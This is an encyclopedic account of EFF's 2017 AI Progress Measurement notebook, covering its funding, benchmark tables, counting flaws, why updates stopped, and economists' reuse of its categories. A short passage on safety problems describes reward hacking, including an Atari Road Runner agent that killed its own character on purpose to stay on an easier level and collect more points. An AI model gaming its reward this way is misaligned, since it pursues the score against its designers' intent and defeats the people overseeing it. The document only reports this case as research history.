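# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's AI Progress Measurement project

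## Who started the project and what it was for

The AI Progress Measurement project was an attempt to record in one public document how well AI systems did on the standard tests of their field, and how quickly the scores were rising. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, launched it in June 2017. Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, led the work. He and his colleague Yomna Nasser wrote the document, a Jupyter file of text, code, tables and graphs that they called the notebook. In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) suggested that readers could use it to see how a subfield was progressing, report new results, look for problems that still lacked a good test, or take the data for their own projects. EFF has since archived the page, with a notice that the project was active during 2017 and has not been updated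 since.

### Benchmarks and their scattered results

The standard tests are benchmarks, which are fixed tests, usually a dataset with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI systems. MNIST, an old and simple benchmark, consists of images of handwritten digits. A system has to name the digit in each image, and its score is the percentage it gets wrong. Because everyone uses the same images and scoring rule, researchers can plot results from different decades on one graph and see the best published result at any date, which they call the state of the art. *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) gives error rates of 0.7 to 0.8 percent for the best MNIST programs of 1998 and 0.21 percent for the best at the time of writing.

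Such figures took work to find because researchers published their results one paper at a time, and each team chose which rival scores to print beside its own. In *Who is the best at X*, Benenson started a public list of computer vision results out of frustration with papers that left out the best competing methods. Constantin's survey, which appeared five months before the EFF project, drew on scattered sources to cover the whole field. Its chess ratings came from a Swedish computer chess association, the Go ratings from a paper in *Nature*, one of the Atari graphs from a blog, the MNIST scores from Yann LeCun's website, and the language results from a wiki.

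EFF said in its launch post that it started the project because there was no good single place to find the state of the art, and because some problems were still so hard that they had no benchmark. Others noticed the same gap in 2017. That November, a group that included the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham released the first AI Index, a collection of figures on AI research, teaching and business. Shoham told Stanford News (2017) that "in many ways, we are flying blind" in discussions of AI.

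### EFF, Eckersley and the grant

Collecting machine learning scores was an unusual project for EFF, a digital rights group founded in 1990. In 2015 it still spent the largest part of its budget on lawsuits. Eckersley ran its smaller programming team, which had grown from two people to about ten, out of a staff of roughly 70. The team wrote software to protect ordinary users, such as HTTPS Everywhere, a browser add-on that switches websites to encrypted connections. It also worked on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for encryption.

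EFF had also tried to change behaviour by publishing measurements. After Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, it published scorecards showing which email providers encrypted messages on their way to other providers. By Eckersley's own account, the share that did so rose from about one third to two thirds within a year, and engineers at three or four of the 20 largest providers thanked EFF for helping them win the argument at work. The leaks must also have pushed the companies, but Eckersley had seen a public table of results do some good.

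*A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) records the first of three conversations with Eckersley. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was then working out what to fund on the risks of advanced AI, published notes of all three before they gave EFF money for the subject. The first conversation moved from surveillance to the distant future. EFF wanted a court ruling to stop the US National Security Agency from using machine learning to choose which email accounts to seek warrants for. Eckersley favoured public reports on how many military drones a government has and what it does with them. He also saw a risk that power would end up with a small group of people, because most AI development took place privately in large companies. He thought more openness might reduce that risk but could have drawbacks.

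In August 2015 the analyst Luke Muehlhauser asked Peter Eckersley which computer security research seemed unimportant then but might take decades and might matter a great deal once AI was much more capable. One of his answers, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), was defences for AI systems that guard other systems, since an attacker might learn to fool them as a con artist fools a human guard. He also thought engineers would have to rebuild computer hardware from the ground up before anyone could safely run important AI on it.

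By May 2016 Open Philanthropy was asking how it could support policy and strategy work on the long-term outcomes of AI. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took part in the third conversation, as did Jeremy Gillula, a technologist at EFF. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) includes Gillula's estimate that important technical developments would have a lead time of one to two years. It also includes an estimate that an AI company would need about ten years to build security good enough to keep expert thieves away from its programs. If both estimates are right, a company that waits for clear signs will start years too late, and a running record of progress would be useful. Nobody in any of the three conversations proposed one. According to the notes of the third, EFF regarded AI safety as an experimental area but was willing to explore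 certain issues under contract.

Open Philanthropy awarded EFF $199,000 that November. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016), Open Philanthropy wrote that the money was for "preliminary work on policy-relevant questions related to progress in artificial intelligence". It said Eckersley would lead the work and was chosen for his background in technology policy and advocacy. The page does not mention a notebook, a database or benchmarks. Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, described the purpose even more loosely in *Electronic Frontier Foundation — AI Scenarios and Social Impacts*, as support for Eckersley's work on AI within a programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

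In the notebook, Eckersley and Nasser acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support for EFF's work on the project. The $199,000 grant therefore very probably helped pay for the notebook, but it covered a broader subject, and neither the grant's page nor the notebook gives the notebook's share.

### What EFF hoped to learn

Eckersley announced the project on June 20, 2017. *Calling All Machine Learning Researchers* (Davis, 2017) credits the launch post to him and his colleague Gennie Gebhart. The post opened with the gap between hype and real progress. The question was which problems machine learning had solved well, which it was close to solving, and which remained exceptionally hard. This can be answered for each kind of task, and benchmark results are reasonable evidence for the answers.

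When Eckersley invited researchers to contribute in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, some readers dismissed AI as programs that follow rules. Someone replying for the project pointed them to its data on answering questions about pictures, reading comprehension and learning to play Atari games from the screen alone. AI was making progress on all three, although the rules were either absent or hard to discover.

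EFF's main interest, however, was policy. It wanted to know "what types of AI we need to start engaging with" in law, in politics and in technical safety. In the launch post, it argued that badly designed or badly used machine learning can violate privacy, threaten safety and deepen inequality, and that journalists, policy makers and users should be able to see such problems coming. A table of scores can show how often a program names the right object in a photograph, but it takes further argument to work out whether police forces will buy the program and what a court should do about it. Eckersley and Nasser seem to have known this, since they wrote that EFF was ultimately most interested in the implications of AI but that they were concentrating on gathering the data first.

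In the questions and answers that came with the project's code, Eckersley and Nasser said they would like the project to become a self-sustaining community effort backed by a coalition of organisations. They had already discussed this with people at OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, and at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University.

### The collections it merged

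Much of the notebook came from other people's lists, and Eckersley and Nasser credited eight earlier collections. They searched the research literature themselves only where blog posts, specialist websites and review articles left gaps.

Benenson's website was the largest source for computer vision. Dozens of contributors had sent in results, and Benenson had checked every entry once. The site held 50 results for MNIST, 49 for CIFAR-10 and 31 for CIFAR-100. In the two CIFAR benchmarks, programs classify tiny colour photographs. Eckersley and Nasser wrote a program to copy the results and then edited them by hand. The original page of their *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* still lists dozens of the website's results on finding objects and judging body poses as "not yet imported".

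Jack Clark of OpenAI and the policy researcher Miles Brundage supplied a general collection of AI progress measurements. In *Modeling progress in AI* (2015), Brundage had complained that people made all sorts of claims about the pace of AI but seldom specified them well enough for anyone to test them or project them forward.

Constantin's survey brought together trends in games, images, speech, translation and language. Constantin also tried to identify what deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) had changed, and found that it had produced sudden jumps in image and speech recognition, but no clear break from the existing trend in strategy games or most language tasks.

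Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was the oldest of the four reports and the least like a list of winners. Grace wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and examined how much of the improvement in computing came from better methods and how much from faster machines. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* lists the six domains, which include chess and Go programs, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations and some forms of machine learning. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats that estimate with the label "low confidence".

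The other four collections were more specialised: a history of chess program ratings, Gabriel Synnaeve's table of speech recognition results, a survey of visual question answering by Qi Wu and colleagues, and Eric Yuan's comparison of reading comprehension datasets.

### Was it a forecasting project?

The notebook might seem to be forecasting infrastructure, given these sources. Grace had collected data out of interest in how algorithms would develop after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. Brundage made public forecasts and later scored them. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (January 2018), Brundage named the EFF project and the AI Index as signs that people had begun to take the study of AI progress more seriously.

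Eckersley and Nasser were more modest, saying that they did not know when AGI would happen and that the project was "not meant to answer this question". They wanted to supply data for conversations about the current state of the art. Someone else could use the notebook to make a forecast, but two cases show how much work that would still take.

Constantin first thought that progress in image recognition was slowing down, but later withdrew this view. Accuracy cannot pass 100 percent, so gains in accuracy have to shrink as programs get better. A fairer measure is −log e, where e is the error rate. It has no ceiling and rises by the same amount each time the error rate halves. On that scale, progress in the ImageNet contest, a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, was roughly a straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012.

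In the notebook's ImageNet table, the winning error rate fell from 28.2 to 25.8 percent between 2010 and 2011, and from 3.6 to 3.0 percent between 2015 and 2016. The later gain was only a quarter as large in percentage points, but it removed about 16 percent of the remaining errors, compared with 9 percent for the earlier one. Progress could therefore be described as slowing or steady depending on the scale, and a forecaster has to decide which scale matters.

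Brundage's Atari forecasts ran into another difficulty. The usual scale for these games sets random play at 0 and a professional games tester at 100:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Early in 2017 Brundage plotted the past scores, extended the trend by eye, and gave 80 percent odds that the best median score across about 50 games would end the year between 300 and 500. A system called Ape-X reached 434, and Brundage counted the forecast as correct. But Ape-X used far more computing power than its predecessors. The best median score Brundage knew of from a system with resources like those of 2016 was 223, which would make the forecast wrong. Nobody could have settled the question from the notebook, because the project did not track the speed and efficiency of training. Eckersley and Nasser confirmed this when asked,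 and said they would love to track them.

EFF went beyond its data once, when a British House of Lords committee asked how AI would develop over the next 5, 10 and 20 years. In *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, Eckersley, Gillula and Williams (2017) cited the notebook as evidence of rapid advances on a very wide range of problems. They stressed that the future pace was highly uncertain, but gave "some possibility" of drastically transformative AI within 10 to 30 years. The notebook supports the statement about rapid advances, but the range of years is a judgement that the submission does not calculate from the scores.

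Judging by the same submission, the notebook was less helpful for the policy aim. EFF thought most AI was too speculative and immature to regulate in 2017. It made an exception for systems that help decide matters like prison sentences and credit, where bias was already a serious problem. As far as Eckersley and colleagues knew, the well-documented harms came from comparatively simple statistical models, not complex neural networks. The notebook had a few entries on fairness, but most of its scores tracked the best research systems, and a simple model used in court can cause harm without being close to the state of the art.

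## How the notebook recorded progress and what it held

Eckersley and Nasser's notebook was a program as well as a document. Each time someone ran it, the code assembled the list of problems, drew the graphs, printed the tables and counted the entries. The archived page on EFF's website shows no totals, but two copies from 2017 do. The earlier copy, on a personal website, has results up to August 21, and the later one, which EFF hosted, has results up to September 20.

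### Problems, metrics and measurements

Eckersley and Nasser put problems at the top of the structure. By a problem, they meant the ability to learn an important kind of task, such as image classification. A problem could have subproblems, which were easier cases of it or skills that a system needed first. It could also have metrics, which were ways of measuring progress, usually benchmarks. A measurement was one algorithm's score on one metric on one date.

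Ideally, a metric specified both the skill a program had to learn and the kind of data it could learn from. The data can make a large difference. Facebook's bAbI benchmark consists of 20 kinds of simple reasoning question about short texts, and the notebook had one metric for programs trained on 10,000 examples of each kind and another for programs trained on 1,000. A program called QRN answered 99.7 percent of the questions correctly after training on the larger set and 90.1 percent after training on the smaller one. Eckersley and Nasser counted the first metric as solved and the second as unsolved.

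Problems also had tags. Most named a subject, such as vision, language or safety, but three compared the task with human ability. The tag "agi" meant that most capable humans could do the task, so an AGI could too. "Super" was for tasks that only the very best humans or human organisations could do, and "verysuper" was for tasks beyond even them. Eckersley and Nasser called human performance a very arbitrary standard, though a familiar one, and some of their choices show why. They classed reading scientific papers as a superhuman task because hardly anyone can follow papers across many fields. They also left the "agi" tag off the task of avoiding reward hacking, which is when a system collects its reward in a way its designers did not intend. They reasoned that humans often fail at this too, and gave addiction as an example.

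In September 2017, 27 of the 58 problems had the "agi" tag and two had "super". "Verysuper" did not appear in the count. With so many problems under one tag, the scale did little to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

### What counted as solved

The printed list marks each metric as "SOLVED", "not solved" or "?". The code allowed a metric to have a target score, which in several cases seems to have been human performance. For picking out music without singing, Eckersley and Nasser gave human performance as 99 percent. The best program scored 82.5 percent, and the metric is marked "not solved". The Hutter Prize metric measures how few bits a program needs to encode each character of English text, and the notebook cites estimates of about 1.3 bits for humans. This metric is unsolved in the August copy but solved in the September copy, with a best score of 1.27 bits.

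A question mark in the list probably means that a metric has no target. The metric for a single system that could solve every other solved problem in the notebook is listed with a question mark, although the code gives it the value "unsolved". CIFAR-100 also has a question mark, despite having more than 30 results.

Three metrics were labelled "solved" without any scores. Two were methods for adjusting a classifier so that it makes certain kinds of mistake equally often for different groups of people. The third was federated learning, which trains a shared model across many users' devices without collecting their raw data. Eckersley and Nasser typed the label into the code and linked to a paper that described the method. For these three, "solved" meant that somebody had published a technique, not that the harm had stopped, since the text beside the two fairness metrics describes biased decisions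 as "severe and widespread" in criminal justice, lending and other fields.

### From a paper to a graph

In July 2017, *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* introduced C51, a program that learns Atari games by trial and error. A paper like this has a long table with a score for every game. Eckersley and Nasser had a small program, called a scraper, that split such a table into separate measurements after a contributor copied it from the PDF and pasted it in. One paper could add dozens of entries. The entry for the game Alien contained the date July 21, 2017, the name "C51 noop", a score of 3,166 points and the paper's title.

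"Noop" means that the game began with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, so that the program met different situations. Other entries are labeled "hs", which means that the game began from a position in a human expert's game. The kind of start can change the score a great deal. A program called Duel scored 4,461 points on Alien from idle starts and 1,487 from human ones. The same table contains both scores, so readers need to separate the two kinds of start before using it to measure progress on Alien.

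The notebook has an entry for C51, even though its score did not beat Duel's older one. Eckersley and Nasser mainly wanted results that were at or near the best of their time, but they also accepted others that gave a sense of the field.

Contributors were to date each result by the first version of the paper that contained it. If a later version improved the score, they were to keep the original score and date, or enter both versions if both were interesting. For conference and journal papers, Eckersley and Nasser kept a table that converted the venue's name into a date. The dates of older entries look less precise. Of the 20 MNIST results from before 2012, 19 are dated July 1, which must be a stand-in for papers with only a recorded year. The graphs are good enough for showing trends over several years, but not for deciding which of two old papers came first.

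Contributors typed in many of the other results by hand. By September each table linked to an editor on GitHub, the site that hosted the code. Readers could use it to add or correct a score and send the change to EFF for approval, and researchers could submit their own results this way. Staff at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence reported that their system Aristo scored 61.3 percent on elementary school science exam questions without diagrams and 36.3 percent on those with diagrams. Yann Bayle, another contributor, had led the work behind both the music dataset and the 82.5 percent result on it.

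When run, the notebook sorted each metric's results by date, printed them as a table and drew a graph. It also saved all of the problems, metrics and measurements to a JSON file, a plain text format that made the data easy to reuse in other programs, though Eckersley and Nasser warned that the file's layout might change. The documentation of *sota extractor*, a tool from the results website Papers with Code, lists EFF's results among its sources.

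### The ImageNet series

The notebook's ImageNet table has one contest result for each year from 2010 to 2017, and one extra entry from April 2015.

| Date | Entry | Error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | NEC UIUC | 28.2 |
| October 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 |
| October 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4 |
| November 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
| August 2014 | VGG | 7.4 |
| April 2015 | "withdrawn" | 4.6 |
| December 2015 | MSRA | 3.6 |
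| September 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0 |
| July 2017 | WMW | 2.25 |

The error fell to about a twelfth of its starting level over seven years. The sharp drop in 2012 came from AlexNet, the neural network that drew much of the field to deep learning. The drop between the 2014 and 2015 contests was proportionally larger, at about half. The extra entry from April 2015 has "withdrawn" in place of a program's name but still includes its score. A script that took the lowest error to date would therefore treat a withdrawn result as the state of the art for eight months.

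The error rate is more lenient than it sounds. ImageNet's rules for the 2012 contest let a program give up to five labels for each image and counted only the best match, because the organisers did not want to penalise a program for naming another object in the picture. An error of 2.25 percent therefore means the right label was missing from all five guesses for about one in 44 images. It does not show how often the first guess was right.

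Eckersley and Nasser marked ImageNet as solved, which is fair by the human standard, although the date depends on which human error rate is used. In 2014 the researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that he could get the error down to 5.1 percent with concentrated effort. About ten people from his lab got 12 to 13 percent with less effort. The 2013 entry beat the lab members' error rate, but Karpathy's figure stood until 2015. By another estimate, a person making every possible effort might reach 2.4 percent, which no system beat until 2017.

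The series is strong evidence that programs became very good at assigning photographs to 1,000 fixed categories, but much weaker evidence about vision in general, as other tables in the same notebook show. In visual question answering, a program answers a question about a picture. The best score on the newer version of the main benchmark was 70.3 percent in July 2017, the same month the ImageNet error reached 2.25 percent.

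Even these scores partly reflect guesswork. On a version with drawn scenes, the best program got 70.4 percent, but an entry called "LSTM blind", which answered from the question alone, got 57.2 percent. When researchers revised the photograph version so that the picture would matter more, the best score for a method called MCB fell from 66.5 percent to 62.3 percent.

### Totals and the weight of Atari

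EFF's September copy of the notebook contains 58 problems, 134 metrics and 1,702 measurements. It lists 62 metrics as solved, and 34 problems have no metric. The August copy contains 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements, with 61 metrics listed as solved and the same 34 problems lacking a metric. The problem added between the two copies was answering science exam questions, and all five new metrics belong to it. The additional solved metric was the Hutter Prize.

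Sixty-two out of 134 is 46 percent, but the September list, sorted by subject, shows why this doesn't mean AI had solved nearly half of what researchers could measure in 2017.

| Subject | Metrics | Solved | Not solved | Question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 58 | 46 | 12 | 0 |
| Vision | 27 | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Language | 17 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Speech recognition | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Science and programming | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
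| Strategy games | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Fairness and privacy | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Eckersley and Nasser counted each Atari game as a separate metric but the whole ImageNet contest as one. Without Atari, 16 of 76 metrics were solved in September, or 21 percent (15 of 71 in August). Three of those 16 were the fairness and privacy methods that had no scores. The subject with the most solved metrics was the one they had divided most finely. If they had treated Atari as one benchmark with an average score, as many researchers did, the headline figure would have dropped by more than half without any change in what AI could do.

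The tags had the same flaw. The notebook tags 82 metrics as "world-modelling", meaning that the task needs some grasp of how the world works, and 47 of them are solved. The 82 include all 58 Atari games, and only one of the other 24 metrics is solved. Atari games probably also supplied more than half of all the measurements, since the tables for games such as Alien and Amidar have 20 entries each.

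A low count would also be misleading. Outside Atari, 39 of the 76 metrics are marked with a question mark, so the status of more than half is undetermined. According to the notebook's printed output, the 34 problems without metrics include some that had no benchmark in the open literature and others whose benchmark nobody had added yet. The individual tables are far more informative than any of the totals. Later projects found more careful ways to combine benchmarks into one number.

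### Safety problems without scores

Eckersley and Nasser gave the safety tag to 11 problems. Five of them, including reward hacking, safe exploration and scalable supervision, came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Safe exploration is the problem of learning that an action is catastrophic without ever trying it. Scalable supervision is the problem of guiding a system whose behaviour people can check only some of the time. The other six ranged from limiting how often an AI agent can copy itself to detecting security bugs in software. Bug detection also had the tag "unsafe" because the same tool helps attackers.

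Ten of the 11 safety problems had no metric. The exception was detecting pedestrians, bicycles and other obstacles, which matters for self-driving cars. It had five metrics, all of them pedestrian datasets, but none had any results, so the notebook recorded no progress in safety. A detector that reports more objects will miss fewer pedestrians but raise more false alarms, so researchers publish a curve of the trade-off. The notebook could store only one number per measurement, and Eckersley and Nasser left a note in the code that they still had to choose a scale.

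Most of these problems had no metric because the field had few safety benchmarks in 2017. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, are an exception. The notebook lists resistance to them as a problem with no metric, but a well-known paper in its MNIST table had measured it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, reported how often altered digits fooled their program, but the table includes only its error of 0.78 percent on ordinary digits.

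The notebook has a similar gap on reward hacking. Eckersley and Nasser included a video from work by Saunders and colleagues on the Atari game Road Runner. Without human oversight, the program might kill its own character on purpose to stay on level 1, where it could collect more points than on level 2. Human oversight fixed this. Road Runner is one of the 46 games labeled "solved". The programs that earned it that label may not have done this, but readers could not tell from a table of points if they had.

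### Errors and omissions

Some errors are minor. The notebook lists the game Pitfall twice, as "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!", so it covers 57 Atari games, not 58. Both entries are unsolved, so the duplicate doesn't change the number of solved metrics. The notebook also lists writing software from a description as two separate problems. One problem has the misspelled tag "languge", which the code counts as a separate subject.

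Merging other people's lists created duplicates. The speech table has two entries from one 2014 paper, *Deep Speech*, with the same error of 12.6 percent but different names and dates 16 days apart. A 2013 paper appears to have been entered twice as well. The total of 1,702 measurements is therefore a little too high. Entering data by hand also led to mistakes. In the August copy, the reading comprehension programs DCN+ and RMR have identical scores to three decimal places on both scales. The September copy gives DCN+ higher scores, so somebody had evidently corrected the error.

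Eckersley and Nasser said that they had not carefully checked which version of a paper the first 100 or so measurements came from. If a score appeared only in a revision but the entry uses the original's date, the progress will appear earlier than it happened. They asked contributors to link to an exact version from then on, so that unchecked entries would stand out.

Other scores are correct but hard to compare. The chess table combines ratings from two lists with different opponents and hardware. The program Rybka was rated 2,995 on one list in May 2006 and 2,902 on the other in December, even though the December version was newer. Deep Blue's rating comes from the question-and-answer site Quora.

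The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, has a deeper problem because its questions change every year. The chatbot Rose scored 89.2 percent in 2014 and 75 percent in 2015. The other chatbots that entered in both years also did worse in 2015, so it is more likely that the questions got harder than that the chatbots got worse. Eckersley and Nasser knew the metric was unstable and suggested giving each year's questions to the best chatbots of earlier years.

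The notebook's largest omission was the resources used in training, and this omission also made Brundage's Atari forecast so hard to judge. Training times appear only in the names of a few entries, such as "A3C FF (1 day)", which has 182 points on Alien, while "A3C FF" has 518. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, which uses Atari as one of its two case studies, argues that measures of progress should include hardware, development time and other resources. It defines an advance as anything that allows better performance with the same resources or the same performance with fewer. By that definition, a program that matched the best Alien score with a hundredth of the computing power would be a major advance, but the notebook's graph would show it only as another point level with the old record.

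## Why updates stopped and who kept using the data

The notebook was still growing in September 2017, when it had 66 more measurements than a month earlier. EFF's archive notice dates the last updates to that year but gives no reason why they stopped, so any explanation has to be inferred from the dates, the working methods and the people involved.

### What the dates show

On September 10, 2018, the Partnership on AI (2018), a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups, announced that Eckersley would be its first director of research. The announcement listed measuring AI progress among his prior work but mentioned no plan to continue the notebook. He stayed connected to EFF as a fellow. If the archive notice is right, updates had stopped at least eight months before he left, so his move cannot have caused the stop, although it must have made a restart less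 likely.

The code may have changed later than the notice suggests. In 2026, SourcePulse's *AI-metrics*, a tracking page for the project's files on GitHub, dated the last commit (a saved change) to five years earlier, or around 2021. The page does not describe the commit, which could be anything from new results to a corrected typo, so it is weak evidence that anyone was still recording AI progress then.

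Eckersley remained interested in the subject. In *About Peter Eckersley*, he listed later projects that included SafeLife, a benchmark for the safety of programs that learn by trial and error, and tests of overconfidence in large language models. The notebook's safety section had lacked a benchmark like SafeLife. He also co-founded the AI Objectives Institute and still listed "measuring progress in the field as a whole" among his interests. He died in September 2022.

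### How a contributor added a result

Eckersley and Nasser wrote the first instructions for contributors for programmers who had "already worked a lot with git", a program that tracks changes to files. A contributor had to install Git, Jupyter and several code libraries, make a personal copy of the project on GitHub and download it. They also had to set up a filter that removed the notebook's printed output before each save. Without the filter, two people who ran the notebook could end up with clashing versions even if they had edited different parts. After this setup, the contributor could edit the data, upload the change and ask EFF to accept it.

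Microsoft's Azure service let people run the notebook without installing anything, but the paper archive arXiv seemed to block requests from Azure, so the notebook could not look up paper details automatically. Azure also changed some special characters, and someone had to resolve the differences when merging the files.

Eckersley and Nasser evidently saw the problem. In the later version of the instructions, they listed the edit button beside each table first, as "the easiest way", and described the full procedure as "fairly involved". They had also moved most of the data into separate subject files that people could edit without opening the notebook.

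### The likely causes

A shortage of people is the best-supported explanation for why updates stopped. Eckersley and Nasser explained a missing dataset by saying that "there are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!" The early instructions credit two other contributors, Owain Evans and EFF's Gennie Gebhart. The August copy adds Yann Bayle and the archived page adds Dustin Schwenk, for a total of four, whereas Benenson's list of computer vision results had attracted dozens. The archived page doesn't mention the coalition that was supposed to take over, and it still gives an EFF address as the contact.

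Eckersley also had plenty of other work. A list on his website, *Tagged “ai”*, includes pieces on malicious uses of AI, self-driving cars, Google's work for the US military and how armed forces should plan for AI. If the notebook depended on him to keep it updated, it would have suffered. But Nasser was an equal author, and the code was public, so anyone could have copied the project and continued it. Dependence on Eckersley would therefore explain why updates stopped only if nobody else was motivated enough to take over.

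The difficulty of entering data is a weaker explanation. It probably put off researchers who only wanted to report one score, and the authors' changes suggest they thought so too. But the edit button had removed most of that difficulty before updates ended. A researcher with a new result in late 2017 needed only a GitHub account and a few minutes.

The literature kept growing, so the work had no end. At the pace of that last recorded month, the notebook would have gained about 800 measurements a year, and somebody would have had to find, date and check each one. Some of that month's 66 measurements were probably older results that filled gaps, so the figure is a poor guide to how many new papers appeared. The number of papers also doesn't explain why all the updates stopped. The ImageNet series needed only one new line a year, and a tired team could have kept a few such series and dropped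 the rest.

Funding may also have mattered, because Open Philanthropy is the only funder credited in the notebook, and a project with one funder is fragile. But updating the tables mostly took time rather than money, and neither the credits nor the archive notice links the end of the work to the end of the grant.

EFF may instead have stopped because it had finished what it set out to try. In the launch post, it called the project an experiment and asked, "Is this information useful to the machine learning community?" In the August copy of the notebook, it called the project a pilot. By 2026, 445 GitHub users had bookmarked the project, which shows some interest, but bookmarking takes one click and adds no data.

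### From benchmark scores to occupations

Economists began using the notebook within six months of its launch and were still using work based on it in 2025. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Manav Raj and Robert Seamans of New York University's business school wanted to know which occupations AI was affecting most, leaving open whether it would replace workers or help them. In their 2017 paper, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, they started from 16 categories of AI in the notebook. They measured progress on each metric with a logarithmic function of the error rate, then combined the metrics in each category, such as the eight for image recognition, into a single slope.

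| Category | Slope |
|---|---|
| Real-time video games | 0.2710 |
| Image recognition | 0.2300 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.1890 |
| Visual question answering | 0.1490 |
| Generating images | 0.0925 |
| Speech recognition | 0.0810 |
| Abstract strategy games | 0.0180 |
| Language modelling | 0.0127 |
| Translation | 0.0091 |
| Seven other categories | 0 |

The seven slopes set to zero include those for conversation, writing programs from a description and detecting pedestrians. Felten and colleagues chose zero because the notebook had little or no information on past progress, so missing data affected the scores in the same way as no progress. The other slopes are also questionable. Video games, which in the notebook meant Atari, have a slope about 30 times that of translation, and it is doubtful that AI had changed work that uses game-playing skills 30 times as fast as work that uses translation.

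To link AI progress to jobs, Felten and colleagues used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension and manual dexterity. With help from computer science doctoral students, they decided which AI categories related to which abilities, and called the result "rudimentary". An occupation's score was the sum of the measured progress related to each ability, weighted by how important and how prevalent the ability was in that occupation.

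Airline pilots ranked as the most affected, followed by physicists and surgeons. Models ranked as the least affected and telemarketers the second least. As a check, Felten and colleagues looked at which occupations the government planned to redefine in 2018, reasoning that AI would have changed the content of the most affected jobs. Three of the top ten occupations were due for a new definition, compared with none of the bottom ten. Across all occupations, the correlation between the scores and planned redefinition was statistically significant, but at 0.0735 it accounted for only about half of one percent of the variation. The scores had no significant correlation with changes in employment. They had a negative correlation with wages (−0.1682), but Felten and colleagues warned against reading too much into it.

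The published version, *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018), covers advances from 2010 to 2015 and again uses planned changes in occupational descriptions as the check. Its data record, *Replication data for* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018), lists O*NET and EFF's project as its sources. A longer paper, *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019), turned the method into a measure called AI Occupational Impact, which still depended on advances in each application.

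### The scores without the progress

In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) introduced a new measure, AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE), that left out measured progress. They intended it to look forward instead of back. They kept ten AI applications for which EFF had recorded progress since 2010 and based their definitions on EFF's. They then surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about how closely each application related to each of the 52 abilities.

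The survey gives a relatedness score $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for application $i$ and ability $j$. Adding up the ten scores gives the exposure of the ability, $A_j$. The exposure of occupation $k$ is the average of these values over all 52 abilities, weighted by each ability's prevalence $L_{jk}$ and importance $I_{jk}$ in the occupation:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}, \qquad \text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j\, L_{jk}\, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk}\, I_{jk}}$$

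Suppose there were only two abilities, reading with an exposure of 6 and lifting with an exposure of 1. The weights are prevalence times importance.

| Occupation | Weight of reading | Weight of lifting | Weighted sum | AIOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Paramedic | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Roofer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The paramedic has the highest sum because the job needs more of every ability. Dividing by the total weight corrects this and puts the clerk first. The 2017 method had no such division, which helps explain why surgeons ranked so high. In the 2021 data, surgeons have the third-highest sum of all occupations but fall to 387th place after the division, while physicists, who rely on a narrower set of mental abilities, fall only from fourth to 61st. Finally, Felten and colleagues rescaled the scores of all 774 occupations so that the average is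 zero and the standard deviation is one. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest scores, and dancers the lowest.

The AIOE uses EFF's categories but none of EFF's measurements. The index's formula has no term for how well AI systems perform, so better translation software, for example, would not change any occupation's score. Felten and colleagues gave all ten applications equal weight for simplicity and to avoid arbitrary choices.

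The categories still reflect what people happened to enter in 2017. Nine of the ten are the categories that had a slope above zero in the 2017 draft. The tenth is recognising instrumental music, the subject of Bayle's dataset, and it counts as much as language modelling. Conversation and programming are missing, although both later became everyday uses of AI.

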